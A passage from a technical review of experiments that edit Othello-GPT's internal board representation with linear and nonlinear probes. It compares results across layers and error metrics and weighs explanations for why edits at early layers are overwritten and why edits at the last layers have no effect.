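is the effect of adding an edit at layer $k$ to edits at all the layers after it. Since $E(3)$ is higher than $E(4)$, adding layer 3 makes the result worse when layers 4 to 8 are also edited. An edit at layer 3 alone might still work, fail or do harm. Likewise, the success at $L_s = 4$ doesn't mean that layer 4 would be enough by itself.

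The curve is even less informative about the later layers. Every run edits layer 8, so the sweep cannot show whether that edit adds anything to the earlier ones. The sweep covers only eight of the 255 ways to choose one or more of the eight layers to edit. Editing only layers 4 to 6, for instance, would test whether the edits at layers 7 and 8 are needed.

Starting later also means making fewer edits, so the higher error of late starts could come from the edits' depth, their small number, or both. Editing the same number of layers at different depths would separate these effects.

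The run with $L_s = 8$ is the only one that edits a single layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that editing only one layer still had a positive effect in this sweep. They think the effect was weaker than in runs that edit more layers because information from the unedited positions leaks into later layers. This explanation cannot apply to layer 8, because there is no later block to bring in information from earlier positions. It could apply to a single edit at layer 4, but the sweep contains no such run.

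The run with $L_s = 8$ is still a useful control, because an edit at layer 8 can affect the output only through the unembedding. If this direct effect explained the success at $L_s = 4$, editing layer 8 alone should work about as well. It works less well, which suggests that the blocks between the edits contribute to the success.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also argue that the success of editing several layers supports the finding that each layer represents the board. The curve supports this only in part, because adding layers before the fourth makes the edits less accurate. The early layers may still represent the board in a form that probes can read but these edits cannot usefully change.

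### Layer 4 or layer 5

The paper's main text gives $L_s = 4$ as the best starting layer, with an error of 0.12 on the natural boards, but an appendix gives $L_s = 5$, with an error of 0.22. The 0.22 comes from a run without the extra penalty described below, so both runs should use the same loss. The paper does not reconcile the two statements.

A numbering mistake could explain the different layer, but not the different error. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference of 0.10, which is about four standard errors for samples of 1,000 cases if each failed case contributes exactly two errors. The figures would be compatible if 0.22 were the result for $L_s = 5$ in the main sweep, but then the appendix would be wrong to call that layer the best. The figures could also come from runs with different settings.

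Edits starting at either layer remove more than 90% of the baseline error, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that edits starting in the middle work. Given the discrepancy, though, it would be unwise to treat layer 4 as a sharp boundary or to base an explanation on what the fourth block in particular computes.

### Holding the other tiles in place

The stream at one position encodes all 64 tiles, so an edit meant for one tile may change others. For example, if the XOR explanation of the nonlinear probes is right, an edit could change the colour that the probe reads by changing the value for whose turn it is. That would also reverse the probe's reading of every other disc, but the loss for one tile doesn't penalise that.

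Li and colleagues tested a loss that includes such a penalty. With $i$ for the edited tile and $j$ for the others, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p^i_\theta(x), B'(i)\big) + \beta \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p^j_\theta(x), B(j)\big).$$

The first term pushes the chosen tile towards its new state, and the second keeps the other 63 tiles as they are on the real board. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Ten values of $\beta$ were tested on the natural boards, with edits starting from $L_s = 5$.

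| Weight $\beta$ | Legal-move error |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not clearly help. Only one of the nine positive values of $\beta$ gives a lower error than $\beta = 0$, and the average error across the nine is 0.48, more than twice the error without the penalty. If the edits had worked mainly by reversing the turn, the penalty should have helped considerably. It may instead limit the intended change, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the other tiles already have a combined weight of 6.3, against 1 for the edited tile.

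The error also jumps between neighbouring values of $\beta$, from 0.77 at $\beta = 0.2$ to 0.19 at $\beta = 0.3$. Li and colleagues report that the edits are robust to the optimizer, step size and number of steps, but the edits are evidently less robust to $\beta$. This jump is several times the difference between the errors reported for $L_s = 4$ and $L_s = 5$, so the best starting layer may depend on how the edit is made as well as on the network.

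## Edits with mine/theirs directions, at one layer or at all of them

Because a linear probe's directions are fixed, a researcher can flip a disc by moving the residual stream along a single vector. This makes it easy to try editing a single layer, which helps answer whether one layer is enough and, if so, which one. The sweep over starting layers left that question open.

### Reversing one coordinate

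Nanda edited one layer and left the later ones alone. For each tile, he took the direction for black minus the direction for white, using the probe he had trained on positions with black to move, and scaled the result to length 1. This vector $d$ points towards "mine" and away from "theirs". The coordinate $x \cdot d$ should then be positive for a disc that is mine and negative for one that is theirs. The edit replaces the coordinate with $-s$ times its value:

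$$x' = x - (1+s)(x \cdot d)\,d$$

The scale $s$ ranged from 0 to 16. With $s = 0$ the edit removes the coordinate, and with $s = 1$ it reverses the sign and keeps the size. With $s > 1$ it reverses the sign and increases the size, so the tile's new state is represented more strongly than its old one was.

One weakness is that the strength of the edit depends on the original coordinate. If the coordinate is 4 for one disc and 0.5 for another, flipping the sign and multiplying by 4 gives −16 and −2. Nanda found that the scale mattered a fair bit, and suspected that setting the coordinate to an absolute value would work better. Multiplication is also a poor way to put a disc on an empty tile, because the coordinate there should be close to zero.

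His first attempt, at layer 5 with $s = 1$, worked well. The first time layer 5 didn't really work, he got good results by editing layer 4 instead. This worked even though the direction was probably a poorer fit there, since his layer-7 probe read the board less well at layer 4 than at layer 5.

Nanda takes this case as evidence that the network doesn't divide its work neatly between layers, and asks whether the layer at which it switches from computing a tile's state to using it might depend on the tile. If so, an average over many edits could show a broad band of effective layers even though each edit worked only in a narrow band.

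The edits were imperfect. When he flipped both F5 and F6 to make G6 illegal, the effect was weaker and more fragile than for a single flip. Newly legal moves also tended to score lower than moves that had been legal all along. He considers, for example, an edit that raises a move's log-probability from −11 to −4, when legal moves normally get about −2. That makes the move about 1,100 times more likely, but its probability is only 1.8%, about a seventh of a normal legal move's.

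He offers several reasons for the shortfall. He had hardly tuned the edits, and the probe came from a different layer. The fifth block may also have used a partly computed board before the edit. Li and colleagues had also trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off activations and so encourages the network to store information redundantly.

Nanda says he didn't cherry-pick these examples, but he had no systematic benchmark. They show that an edit at one layer can work, but not how often it does.

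### Adding a direction at every layer

Nanda and colleagues tested linear edits on 1,000 cases, with the legal-move error as the score. They replaced the multiplication with an addition and repeated it at every layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,w_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the direction of that layer's probe for the tile's new state $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues add the "mine" direction to turn an opposing disc into one's own, and the "empty" direction to erase a disc. They say the earlier nonlinear experiments had only flipped colours, so erasing was a new test.

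| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear edit | Linear addition at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the linear edit removes 96% of the baseline error. Nanda and colleagues call the two methods equally effective, and the figures support that, since the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is about one standard error if each failed case contributes two errors. The nonlinear score equals the one Li and colleagues reported for natural boards, where the baseline was 2.68 instead of 2.723, so it may be their original figure, measured on a slightly different set of cases.

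For erasures, the linear edit is clearly better. The gap between 0.02 and 0.11 is more than five standard errors on the same assumption, and at most 10 of the 1,000 linear edits can have failed. This is a little surprising, because a disc never leaves the board in a real game, so the network has never processed a move list that ends with a played tile empty.

Nanda points out that the direction for "A4 is empty" ought to overlap with the unembedding's vector for A4, since an occupied tile is never a legal move. Erasing the disc on A4 could therefore raise A4's score directly, even if the network made no use of the edited board. If this were the main effect, however, the network would often predict a move to the erased tile when no line of discs makes it legal, and the error is too low to allow many such mistakes.

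Flips allow a similar check. For a given tile and new state, the added vectors are the same in every position, but the moves that the flip makes legal or illegal depend on the discs around the tile. Raising and lowering a fixed set of scores could hardly produce the right moves in so many positions, so some of the blocks must combine the edited tile with the rest of the board. An experiment that edits every layer cannot identify those blocks, because it would succeed just as well if only one of the edits had any effect.

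Nanda and colleagues also edited the representation of captures, which their probes could read almost as well as the board. In each case they picked a tile that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction, to test whether the network would play as if the flip had not happened. The average error fell 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486.

They take this as a test of whether the network uses its record of captures to find the next move. The result is less specific than that because the opponent made the latest move, so every disc that move flipped is now "theirs". A probe for flipped tiles can pick up part of the "theirs" direction, and subtracting the "flipped" direction would then push the tile towards "mine". Removing the "theirs" component from the "flipped" direction before the edit would separate the two effects.

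### How many layers the addition needs

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues plot error rates for different choices of edited layers. They report that the network changes its predictions only if the edit covers enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream and that later blocks continue to use it. They also mention self-repair, in which later blocks compensate for an intervention.

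This finding is hard to square with Nanda's single-layer edits on the same network. The size of the edit may explain part of the difference. The blocks only add to the stream, so a vector added at one layer is still there at the next. If $w^k$ is the direction added at layer $k$, the stream after layer $n$ contains

$$\alpha\,(w^1 + w^2 + \dots + w^n)$$

in addition to its usual contents and any changes in the blocks' own outputs. The probe directions are similar from layer to layer, so these vectors largely add up. By layer 8 the total push can be close to eight times that of a single addition. An experiment that edits more layers with the same $\alpha$ therefore also makes a larger edit, and a small number of layers might have been enough with a larger $\alpha$. Nanda's scale of up to 16 allowed for much larger changes at one layer.

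The gradient edits of Li and colleagues don't accumulate in this way, because their steps shrink once the probe reads the new state.

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) gives further evidence that editing one layer can suffice. Baldwin trained his own network of the same shape on 5 million games and added probe directions at a single layer, with a tuned coefficient. In one example, he flipped two discs after layer 4. The moves that had become illegal disappeared from the predictions, and the newly legal ones got the same probability as the other legal moves. A single-layer edit also worked nearly perfectly for turning an empty tile into a disc.

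These are again selected examples, from a different network, but together with Nanda's cases they make it unlikely that an edit always has to cover many layers. To separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the edit's size, one could keep the total amount added constant, for example by comparing one addition of $8\alpha$ at layer 4 with additions of $\alpha$ at all eight layers.

### Replacing the board through an inverse of the probe

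Adding one tile's direction can change what the probe reads for other tiles. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the directions for tiles $i$ and $j$, adding $\alpha\,w_i$ changes the score for tile $j$ by $\alpha\,w_i \cdot w_j$, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. In an example from Baldwin, flipping A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the edit also turned B2 black in the probe's reading. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one that the probe now read.

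Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu avoided this problem by specifying the whole board. They start from the probe outputs that they want for all 64 tiles and look for a stream that produces them. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a longer report on the same project, give the formula:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z^*}\; \mathcal{L}\big(L(z^*),\, s'\big)$$

Here $L$ is the linear probe, $s'$ is the target output and $z'$ is the new stream. They solve this approximately by gradient descent, replace the stream at the last position of one layer with $z'$, and let the remaining blocks run without further edits.

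The solution is not unique. The probe has 192 outputs and the stream has 512 dimensions, so at least 320 dimensions have no influence on the probe. Gradient descent never changes them, because each step is a combination of the probe's directions. The result therefore depends heavily on where the descent starts, which the formula doesn't specify. If it starts from the original stream, everything the probe doesn't read stays as it was, but if it starts from a random vector, all of that is lost.

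They used this edit in two ways, one of which was to draw saliency maps. For these, they flipped one disc at a time at layer 6 and recorded the change in a chosen move's score. Flips that would make the move legal generally raised its score, and flips that would make it illegal lowered it. The quality of the maps differed noticeably between layers, although the probes at layers 5 to 8 were about equally accurate.

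For the sweep over all layers, they used pairs of games that differ only in the last move. After black opens with C5, for instance, white can play C6 or C4. C6 flips D5 and C4 flips D4, so the two resulting boards differ on four tiles. In such a case the test would run as follows:

1. Run the network on "C5, C4" and store its move scores, which serve as the target.
2. Run it on "C5, C6", and at one layer replace the stream at the last position with one from which the probe reads the board after "C5, C4".
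3. Let the later blocks run and compare the new scores with the target.

Hazineh and colleagues measured the agreement by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games, and repeated the test for each layer and for different game lengths. They found that the edit works mostly in the middle layers. At layers 7 and 8 it seemed to have no effect on the next move, though Chiu and colleagues say more cautiously that it changed the scores very little. Yet the probes are most accurate at those two layers.

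In this test, unlike the single-tile edits, the earlier positions contain nothing that contradicts the target board. The two games share every move but the last, and attention never passes information backwards, so the streams at those positions are identical in both runs. Copying the complete stream of the last position from the first run into the second, at any layer, would therefore make the scores match exactly. An edit that falls short of this must have left out something in the last position's stream that the later computation needs, or kept something that it should have replaced. Leakage from earlier positions, which Li and colleagues gave as the reason for editing several layers, cannot explain the failures here.

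Baldwin made a harsher version of the edit. He multiplied a target board by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix $W$,

$$x' = W^{+} y,$$

where $y$ contains typical probe outputs for the desired state of each tile. This gives the shortest vector that fits the target as closely as possible, and it contains nothing in the dimensions that the probe ignores. The edit thus erases everything else that the stream held. His test was harder in another way too, because the target board came from a different game. The earlier positions then contain moves that contradict it.

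Baldwin was surprised that the network still produced coherent predictions. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, the error, which he defines as the total probability on illegal moves, was lowest at layers 4 and 5, while his probe was most accurate at layer 6. This error doesn't count legal moves that the network fails to predict after an edit, so it would be zero even if the network put all its probability on a single legal move.

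### Cosine similarity and legal-move error

Unlike the legal-move error, the cosine similarity of two lists of move scores depends on the size of every score, so the same edit can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Suppose ten moves are legal on the original board and ten on the target board, with eight legal on both. Suppose also that each legal move scores 9 and each illegal move scores 0, which is roughly the gap in log-probability that Nanda found. The table shows how the two measures rate several outcomes in which every move illegal on both boards stays at 0.

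| Outcome | 8 shared moves | 2 moves legal only before | 2 moves legal only on the target | Legal-move error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Partial change | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.93 |
| New moves slightly too low | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Complete change | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the edit has moved the old moves' scores most of the way and the new moves' scores some of the way. The cosine similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.93, but the legal-move error doesn't change, because the old moves still rank above the new ones. The third row resembles Nanda's imperfect edits, in which newly legal moves scored a little lower than the rest. By the legal-move error, such an edit is a complete success. His edits may therefore have been closer to the benchmark results of Nanda and colleagues than his description suggests.

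Cosine similarity increases even if an edit moves the scores in the right direction without reordering the moves. The lack of any clear change at layers 7 and 8 is therefore stronger evidence than a high legal-move error would have been.

Adding the same number to every score changes the cosine similarity but not the predictions, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the scores in the example were −2 and −11 instead of 9 and 0, the similarity without an edit would be 0.97 instead of 0.80, and a perfect edit could raise it by only 0.03. An increase in similarity therefore can't be converted into a number of corrected moves.

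Chiu and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They report the difference between the edited and unedited values because the similarity is already considerable without an edit. They also suspect that the differences between short and long games come from how many moves have high scores, not from the network. Comparing layers is safer because, for a given set of games, the unedited similarity is the same whichever layer is edited, so a larger increase at one layer than another reflects the edit.

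### The designs side by side

The table lists the linear designs next to the nonlinear sweep. "Released" refers to the network that Li and colleagues published.

| Source | Network | Layers edited | Probe and edit | Score | Sample | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Released | From a starting layer to 8 | Nonlinear black/white, gradient steps | Legal-move error | 1,000 natural and 1,000 unnatural boards | Start at 4 (5 in an appendix) |
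| Nanda | Released | One, usually 5 | Linear, reversed coordinate | Inspection of move scores | A few cases | 5, sometimes 4 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Released | All | Linear mine/theirs, addition | Legal-move error | 1,000 cases | Main result cannot tell |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Own | One, each of 1 to 8 | Linear mine/theirs, learned inverse | Cosine similarity of move scores | 50 games | Middle, no effect at 7 and 8 |
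| Baldwin | Own | One, swept | Linear mine/theirs, pseudo-inverse | Probability on illegal moves | About 28,000 edits | 4 and 5 |

Only the two rows with legal-move error have numbers that can be compared directly. They use the same network and score, start from nearly the same baseline, and reach nearly the same error on flips. But the two methods edit different layers, so their similar errors are evidence about how well the board can be changed, not about which layers to edit.

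In the early layers, the gradient edits of Li and colleagues did more harm than good. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, including the first three, and still reached 0.10, so early edits are not harmful in general. The gradient steps through a nonlinear probe may have damaged the early stream in a way that adding a fixed direction does not, or the early additions may do little enough damage that the later ones make up for it.

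The single-layer sweeps are more informative about which layers are effective, although their scores are on different scales. Hazineh et al. and Baldwin trained separate networks, used different target boards and measured success differently, and both found the best results around the middle layers. Nanda's few cases on the released network fall in the same region. A shared flaw in the scoring is unlikely to explain this agreement. But one sweep used only 50 games and another only a handful of cases, so the results don't show whether layer 4, 5 or 6 is best.

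Both sweeps build the new stream from the probe's 192 outputs, so they test how far the board alone determines the next move at each layer. Other kinds of edit can work at different layers. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that learn more than one version of the game, applies a fixed rotation to the stream at a single layer to convert it to the coordinates the network uses for a version called Iago. At any layer from 1 to 7, this brought the network's play close to its normal standard for Iago. At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but less and less well as the game went on. The rotation transforms the whole stream, including whatever the blocks have computed besides the board, and it works at layer 7, where replacing the board had no effect.

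## Why edits at early layers are overwritten

Li and colleagues give an example in which the network undoes an edit one block later. C4 holds a white disc, and an edit at layer 5 makes the probe read it as black, but the probe for layer 6 reads it as white again. Li and colleagues edit it back to black at layer 6 and the following layers, and eventually the network stops reversing the edit. The predicted moves then match the edited board without a mistake. Their supplementary material contains 100 edited cases, but they don't report how many show this reversal.

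Layer 5 is in the middle of the network, where edits generally work, so an edit there can still succeed despite a correction like this if the later layers are edited too. An edit at layer 2 is more vulnerable to correction because six blocks run after it instead of three.

The two readings of C4 come from different probes, so the edit may have changed something that only the layer-5 probe responds to. Applying the layer-6 probe to the edited stream before the sixth block runs would test this. If C4 already reads white there, the edit did not change the layer-6 probe's reading, so the block had no change in that reading to reverse.

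If the block did restore the colour, there are several possible reasons. Later blocks may keep adding the true colour regardless of the edit, attention may bring it in from unedited positions, or later blocks may respond to the edit by reversing it. The early representation may also be too unreliable to edit properly. More than one of these could be true.

### Later blocks keep adding the true colour

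Suppose that C4's coordinate is positive when the stream represents its true colour and negative when it represents the other one. In an example with invented numbers, the coordinate is +1 at the edited layer, and the edit reverses it to −1. The later blocks then add +3, the same amount they would have added without the edit, so the coordinate ends at +2 and the probe reads the true colour again. The edit is still in the stream, which is why the coordinate ends at +2 rather than +4, but the later additions outweigh it.

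A larger edit would have made the final value negative. If the edit multiplies the reversed coordinate by a scale $s$, as Nanda's did, the final value is $-s + 3$, which is negative only if $s$ is above 3. At an earlier layer, the coordinate might be +0.5, with later blocks adding +3.5, and then $s$ would have to be above 7. Early edits can therefore fail more often even if no block responds to them.

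Addition can also explain why the correction stops after repeated edits. Suppose that the +3 consists of +2 from the sixth block, +1 from the seventh and nothing from the eighth, and that every edit sets the coordinate to −1.

| Layer | Coordinate before the edit | Coordinate after the edit | Next block adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | – |

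The true colour is back at layer 6, and by layer 8 the correction has stopped. In the table, it stops because the blocks have nothing more to add, not because the repeated edits have made the network "more convinced that C4 should be black", as Li and colleagues describe it.

The way to test this is to run the same game with and without the edit and compare what each block adds. Let $c^n$ be the coordinate after block $n$ without the edit and $w^k$ the amount that block $k$ adds to it, and let $\tilde c^n$ and $\tilde w^k$ be the same quantities with the edit. If the edit changes the coordinate at layer $L$ by $e$, then

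$$\tilde c^n - c^n = e + \sum_{k=L+1}^{n}\left(\tilde w^k - w^k\right).$$

If the blocks add what they would have added without the edit, the sum is zero and the difference stays at $e$, which is −2 in the example.

Nanda made half of this comparison by projecting the output of each attention layer and each MLP onto the tile directions in one unedited game. The MLPs added little to the mine/theirs coordinate of most tiles, but a lot to a stripe of tiles that the opponent had just captured. If that is typical, edits at early layers should be overwritten more often for a newly flipped disc than for one that has kept its colour for many moves.

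The mine/theirs probe of Nanda and colleagues is also slightly more accurate after the sixth block, which is indirect evidence that this block still adds to the board. Accuracy may not reflect everything the block adds, since a probe that is right about a tile at +1 is no more accurate at +4. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) follows earlier work in assigning the first five blocks to the board state and the sixth and seventh to valid moves. That division is a useful rough guide, but the correction of C4 happened in the sixth block.

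An early edit may also lose influence in later layers. Each block rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so if the stream grows as blocks add to it, anything written early has less effect. Nanda suggests that the network may clear out old information this way. If the stream doubled in length between layers 2 and 5, an edit made at layer 2 would have half the effect at layer 5, even with its coordinate unchanged.

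### Information from the unedited positions

Attention heads in the later blocks can also copy C4's real colour, or the moves that produced it, from the unedited positions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg attribute the weakness of single-layer edits to this leakage.

Leakage could supply part or all of the +3 in the example. The edit to the last position can't change the earlier positions, so comparing the blocks' outputs with and without the edit won't separate leakage from other kinds of addition. Separating them requires tracing where each addition comes from. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so a researcher can calculate how much each position contributes directly to C4's coordinate, but this leaves out what the MLPs compute from the fetched information.

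Another test is to edit all positions at one layer, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest. For C4, that would mean reversing its coordinate at every position since the disc last changed colour. If this edit holds where an edit to only the last position fails, leakage is probably why the last-position edit fails. If both fail, the blocks may be recomputing the colour from the moves, because reversing the coordinate doesn't remove the record of who played where.

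Leakage can in principle defeat even a perfect edit, and an experiment on a different network suggests that it does. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model that chooses moves in a board game. It uses 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves, and copies the entire residual stream at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. After copying at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the copy came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged.

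This experiment used no probe, so a poor probe can't explain the result. The paper concludes that the late layers turn the board into a move. Leakage is a compatible explanation for the earlier failures, because attention could still carry the original board to the answer position after layer 21. But the result is only suggestive for Othello-GPT, which has to compute the board from moves, whereas this model receives it as input.

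The paired games of Hazineh and colleagues are better evidence about Othello. The two games in each pair share every earlier position, so a contradictory board leaking from those positions cannot explain why the early edits failed.

Edits at early layers could be overwritten because the residual stream still contains a record of the last move. Suppose white has just played C6, and an edit at layer 1 changes the represented board to the one C4 would have produced. The edit changes what the probe reads, but other parts of the stream may still record that the move was C6. Later blocks can combine this record with the earlier moves and compute the original board again, overwriting the edit.

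### Blocks that respond to the edit

Later blocks might also change their output because of the edit. Nanda and colleagues raise this as one of two hypotheses for why their edits had to cover several layers, but they don't test it. They call it the *Hydra effect*, after a finding about language models.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer before and after the change. In one example, when they replaced the output of the attention layer in block 18, the attention layer in block 20 raised the answer's score much more than before. The effects of most other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLPs that had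 been lowering the score now lowered it less. On average, the compensation was only partial.

In the C4 example, the later blocks would have to add +5 instead of +3 to repair the edit completely. The coordinate would then end at +4, as it does without the edit, and the difference $\tilde c^n - c^n$ would shrink from −2 to 0. A probe reads the true colour at both +2 and +4, so the correction that Li and colleagues saw could be either repair or addition. Comparing the blocks' outputs with and without the edit would show which it was.

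A changed output still wouldn't prove that the network has a backup for damaged information. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens without any intervention, and the correction grows with the strength of the previous layer's output. A layer that works this way would also reverse part of an edit, because nothing in its input separates the edit from the previous layer's output.

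Cancellation by the next layer fits the timing of the C4 case, where the colour came back one block later, but the average cancellation is too weak to reverse the edit. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. An edit that moves the coordinate from +1 to −1 changes it by 2, so removing a fifth of that change would leave the coordinate at −0.6. Patrawala and colleagues also found some directions in which the next layer cancels the whole change, so the average may not apply to a particular tile. However, they saw no such mechanism in GPT-2, which has the same design as Othello-GPT.

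To distinguish the two kinds of response, one could also push C4 further towards its true colour, say from +1 to +3. A block that removes a fixed share of the incoming value would bring the coordinate back down, while a backup that acts only when information is missing would leave it unchanged.

### Dropout and redundancy

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, so the network may keep several copies of a tile's colour. Nanda also expects it to have backup circuits.

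Redundant copies of a square's colour can undo an edit without any block responding to it. Suppose the stream holds C4's colour along two directions, and the edit reverses only the one that the probe found. Later blocks can read the other direction and write the true colour back. To look for such copies, one could remove the first probe's directions from the stream and train a second probe on what is left. Nanda suggests this procedure for finding better probe directions. If the second probe still reads C4's original colour after the edit, the edit missed a copy.

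Nanda found a possible sign of a backup circuit in the last MLP. He took two 30-move games with different last moves, so that a certain tile was legal in one and illegal in the other. Copying the value of one sixth-block neuron from the first run into the second recovered 75% of the difference in the tile's score. A neuron in the last MLP had strongly lowered this score in both original runs, but did so much less after the copying. Nanda guesses that this neuron belongs to a circuit for coping with dropout.

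This is weak evidence that the network repairs board edits. The copied neuron raised the tile's score and the last MLP's response raised it further, whereas a repair would have lowered it. The response also concerns the score of a move and happens in the last block, long after the network has finished computing the board.

The role of dropout is unclear. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may even be why GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the correction between neighbouring layers. Nanda recommends retraining Othello-GPT without dropout. If early edits then lasted longer, redundancy would be a good explanation for the overwriting in the original network.

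### Unreliable readings in the early layers

Li and colleagues attribute the harm from early edits to an unreliable board representation in the early layers. Probes do misread more discs there, which can make an edit ineffective. For example, if C4 is white but the probe at layer 1 reads it as black, an edit to black changes almost nothing, and later blocks correct the misreading as they would have without the edit.

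This can account for only some of the failures. The mine/theirs probe misreads about one disc in six at layer 1 and about one in twenty at layer 3, so most early edits start from a correct reading. It also doesn't explain the C4 case, where the probe read the tile correctly before the edit and as black after it, but the next block still restored the true colour. A less accurate probe may also have directions that poorly match the ones the network uses, and editing along them could disturb other tiles. This mismatch would better explain why early edits do damage than why the true colour returns.

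Sorting the early edits by whether the probe read the tile correctly before the edit would test why they fail. If unreliable probe readings are the main problem, edits to correctly read tiles should hold at layer 1 about as well as they do at the middle layers. If later blocks are still adding the true colour, those edits will fail too.

Comparing flips with erasures would also help, because the network computes which tiles are empty much earlier than it computes whose discs are on the others. Nanda and colleagues found that the first block's attention heads write "played" in nearly the opposite direction to the probe's "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The early reading is therefore good and later blocks should have little to add, so erasing a disc should work from an earlier layer than flipping one. Their erasures had a lower error than their flips, but they edited every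 layer, so the result doesn't show which layers the advantage came from.

### What the overwriting shows

Addition currently fits the Othello evidence best. It requires only the ordinary working of the blocks, and it explains both the return of C4's colour and the end of the correction. Leakage probably supplies some of what the blocks add, but the paired games suggest that it doesn't supply all of it. Active repair remains a hypothesis for Othello-GPT.

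Whichever explanation is right, the network's only input is the list of moves. If C4 returns to its true colour, white, after an edit, some later block must be using the moves, or partial results derived from them, that the edit left unchanged. So the network is still computing the board from the moves at these layers.

The early board information may still be used even when edits to it are overwritten. In the invented example, the early +1 makes up a quarter of the final +4, and reversing it to −1 halves the total to +2. The probe reads the same colour either way, so its reading alone wouldn't reveal the difference. If the later blocks had added only +0.5 instead of +3, the same edit would have flipped the colour.

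Early board information may also matter mainly to later positions. In a longer game, attention can carry information from position 20 at layer 2 to positions 21 and after. The experiments discussed here edit the last position of a partial game and score only the next move, so they cannot detect this. A better test would remove C4's coordinate from all positions at an early layer and check whether probes at layer 6 become less accurate.

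The rotation in *MetaOthello* works even at layer 1, which shows that a change at an early layer can last. The rotation converts both a result and the evidence for it, while a single-tile edit changes one result and leaves the evidence for the old one.

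## Why edits at the last layers do nothing

Overwriting by later blocks can't explain why edits fail at the end of the network, because only one block runs after layer 7 and none after layer 8, leaving little or nothing to restore the true board. Li and colleagues report that edits at the deepest layers change the board their probe reads but not the predicted moves. They attribute this to a lack of remaining computation. Knowing how the network turns a board into moves, and in which blocks, helps identify the missing computation.

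### A neuron for one line of discs

The MLPs seem to do most of this work. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, each of their hidden units, or *neurons*, computes

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, where GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. If $w_{\text{in}}$ points along the probe's direction for "D1 is theirs", an opposing disc on D1 makes the neuron more active. If $w_{\text{out}}$ points along the unembedding's vector for a move, an active neuron raises that move's score.

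Nanda read neuron 1393 of the sixth block, which he calls L5N1393, in this way. It led him to the mine/theirs coding. Its input vector mostly matches three tile states: C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Nanda numbers columns from 0, so Li and colleagues would call these tiles C1, D2 and E3. The three tiles are neighbours on a diagonal that starts at the edge of the board. When all three states hold, a disc placed on C0 would flank D1 against E2, so C0 is a legal move. The neuron's output strongly raises the score of C0.

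About 64% of the neuron's input vector lies in the space spanned by the probe's tile directions. That space has at most 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so a random vector would have only about 24% there, if the share refers to squared length. Nanda also took positions from 50 games and looked at those where the neuron was most active, and in all of them D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine".

Nanda acknowledges that this reading of the neuron is incomplete. The neuron's output also slightly raises the score of D1, which makes no sense because D1 already holds a disc. When Nanda compared positions with and without the diagonal pattern, nearly all high activations occurred in positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to activate the neuron strongly, and Nanda did not find the missing condition.

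Even so, the neuron shows why the timing of an edit matters. If an edit at layer 5 turns D1 into "mine", the neuron doesn't activate and adds nothing to the score of C0. The same edit at layer 6 comes after the neuron has run, so the neuron's contribution to C0 is already in the residual stream and stays there, whatever the probe now reads on D1.

### Rule-based neurons in the sixth and seventh blocks

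*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searches for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the tiles it flipped. Each path through a tree has at most four yes-or-no tests. A path that ends in high activation is an AND of conditions, and a tree with several such paths gives an OR of ANDs.

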